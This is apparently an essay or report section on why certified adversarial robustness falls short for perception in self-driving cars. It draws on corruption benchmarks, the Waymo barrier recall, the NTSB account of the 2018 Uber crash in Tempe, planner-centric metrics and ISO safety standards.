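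Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that some loss of accuracy is inevitable because classes overlap. They estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. Those figures appear to be for a budget of 2/255, at which the large network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness* had about 82% accuracy under attack. The estimated limit is probably too low, because it would hold only if stronger attacks could make that network misclassify about another 15% of all test images.

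Yang and colleagues have the better argument about datasets of clearly different objects, but their measurements may not apply to driving. Suppose fog reduces the contrast between a pedestrian and the background to 13 brightness steps. The images with and without the pedestrian are then only 13 steps apart, and an image halfway between them is within 7 steps of both. A detector that is robust at 8/255 on both images must give the halfway image the same answer as each of them. It therefore gives both images the same answer and is wrong about one, however it was trained.

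### Fog, glare and unfamiliar objects

A light fog that mixes 20% white into every pixel raises a pixel value of 0.4 to 0.52, a change of about 31/255. This is almost four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Glare or a raindrop on the lens can change part of an image much more. Such changes are less harmful than an attack of the same size because nobody has chosen them to deceive the network, but a certificate at 8/255 does not cover them.

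Object detectors lose a lot of accuracy in such conditions. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) added artificial noise, blur, snow, fog and other corruptions to test images, and standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance. *COCO-O* (Mao et al., 2023) collected images of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, including bad weather, paintings and cartoons. Faster R-CNN performed 55.7% worse on these than on ordinary photographs. Both results come from older detectors, and cartoons represent road scenes poorly, so the figures for a current driving system could be quite different.

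Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on random noise, masks, common corruptions and changes of style. Using ten times as much training data reduced the errors these changes caused by 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times larger reduced them by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. Adversarial training helped with changes in structure but not in colour, so it may not help at dusk or in low sun. The study did not test any of the models as object detectors.

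In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars because it could let them drive into gates, chains and similar barriers, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency had opened an investigation after several collisions with plainly visible barriers that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A thin chain is hard for cameras and lidar to pick out, but the planning software may also have been at fault. If the detector had missed the chain, proving that its output was stable would not have helped.

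### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report reconstructs what its software did, with times counted back from the impact:

- At 5.6 seconds, radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- From 5.2 to 2.7 seconds, lidar detected her, and the classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
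- At 2.6 seconds, the software classified her as a bicycle.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent but delayed braking for one second, a design meant to prevent unnecessary braking after false alarms.
- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car, which hit her at about 39 mph.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary, so when it gave her that label, it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car.

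The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away, and braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 33 metres. The sensors had therefore provided enough warning.

A robustness certificate for a single camera image or lidar scan would not have prevented this crash. For a scan that the software classified as "other", it would have guaranteed only that small changes to the scan wouldn't change that classification. Requiring the classification to stay consistent over time might have helped, but the car would still have hit her if it had consistently classified her as a stationary object.

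The Safety Board found that the crash was probably caused by the safety driver looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber for failing to adequately assess safety risks and supervise its drivers. Better perception was only one of several things that could have prevented the death.

### Why nobody can yet write "every pedestrian is detected" as a formula

Verifiers have so far relied on people to mark the true boxes in each test image. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian in every image, a verifier would instead need a formula that computes each pedestrian's true position from the pixels.

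Nobody has an exact formula for whether an image contains a pedestrian. The closest thing available is a network trained to find pedestrians, which is the system whose correctness is in question. If an exact formula existed, the car could use it instead of the network.

Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result about perturbation budgets. A distance measure that matched human judgement would always place two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Anyone with such a measure could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing one is as hard as solving the classification problem.

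An image may also lack the information needed to identify what is in the scene. If a parked van completely hides a child, the image may be identical to one without the child. A photograph of a person on the side of a bus can look like a real person. A specification must therefore define what the system should do when the image is ambiguous, such as slowing down beside parked vans, and this requirement applies to the whole car.

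Simulators offer a partial solution, because the position of every object in a simulated scene is known. COMMIT used this approach to certify detection of a car over a range of angles and distances. Researchers could use it to state a requirement for "every pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres away", but the proof would cover only pedestrians and weather that the simulator can draw realistically.

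### Errors that matter to the planner

Even a correct count of detection errors may be a poor measure of safety. Suppose two detectors each find one of the two pedestrians in a scene. One misses a person standing well back from the road, and the other misses a person in the car's lane. Their average precision is the same if their other results match, but only the second miss is likely to cause a collision.

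Mean average precision also ignores timing. A detector that misses a pedestrian in six frames spread over ten seconds has the same recall as one that misses the pedestrian in six frames in a row. Apollo's tracker would keep following the pedestrian in the first case and drop the pedestrian in the second.

A planner-based metric measures how much perception errors change what the car would do. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) runs a planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives probabilities for the car's future positions, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A missed pedestrian makes the score much worse if the car would have braked for them, but barely changes it if the planned path is the same either way.

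A planner-based score depends on which planner is used. If the planner gives too little weight to cyclists, the score will make a missed cyclist seem harmless. An engineer who changes the planner must also repeat the evaluation, whereas mAP stays the same. The two measures therefore work best together, with mAP for comparing detectors in general and the planner-based score for judging one in a particular car.

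### How safety standards divide the problem

International vehicle standards treat different causes of the same missed pedestrian separately:

| Cause | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A camera cable or memory chip fails | ISO 26262, functional safety |
| Glare hides the pedestrian while every part works as designed | ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) |
| Someone breaks into the car's network and alters its images | ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity |
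| The training images include too few people in wheelchairs | ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence, alongside ISO 21448 |

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard that best fits the Tempe crash, because the software failed without a broken part. The standard classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or safe. Manufacturers must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. A certificate helps only with the first task, because it covers an image that somebody already has. Finding unknown hazards takes road tests, simulation and reports from cars in use.

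ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, applies to AI components. It covers a model's data and testing as well as its behaviour, and treats robustness as one of several desirable properties. ISO can issue a publicly available specification with less agreement than a full standard requires.

An adversarial sticker does not fit neatly into this division. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has not broken into any computer. If the same pattern appeared by accident, as dirt or graffiti, it would be a SOTIF problem. Yan and Yin discuss adversarial examples both as a security risk and in relation to SOTIF. A manufacturer has to make sure that its safety and security teams don't each leave such cases to the other.

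### Why robustness is still necessary

A system that is always correct must be robust to any change that leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a pedestrian is equally visible in two nearly identical images and the detector finds the pedestrian in only one, it is wrong about the other. The SSD runway detector that failed after a slight brightness change could fail the same way when a cloud passes, without any attacker.

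Robust training can have other benefits. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, though the benefit disappeared with more data. Robust networks also relied more on features that people recognise, which makes their errors easier to investigate.

Whether these benefits justify the loss of clean accuracy depends partly on how common attacks are. Yang and colleagues note that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary signs. Suppose robust training raises the error rate on ordinary signs from 1% to 4% and lowers it on attacked signs from 80% to 30%. The robust model makes fewer errors overall only if more than about one sign in 18 is attacked. An attacker can choose the signs where an error would be most dangerous, so a designer might accept this trade-off even if attacks were much rarer. But if attacks are very rare, the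 extra errors on ordinary signs could harm more people than the attacks would.
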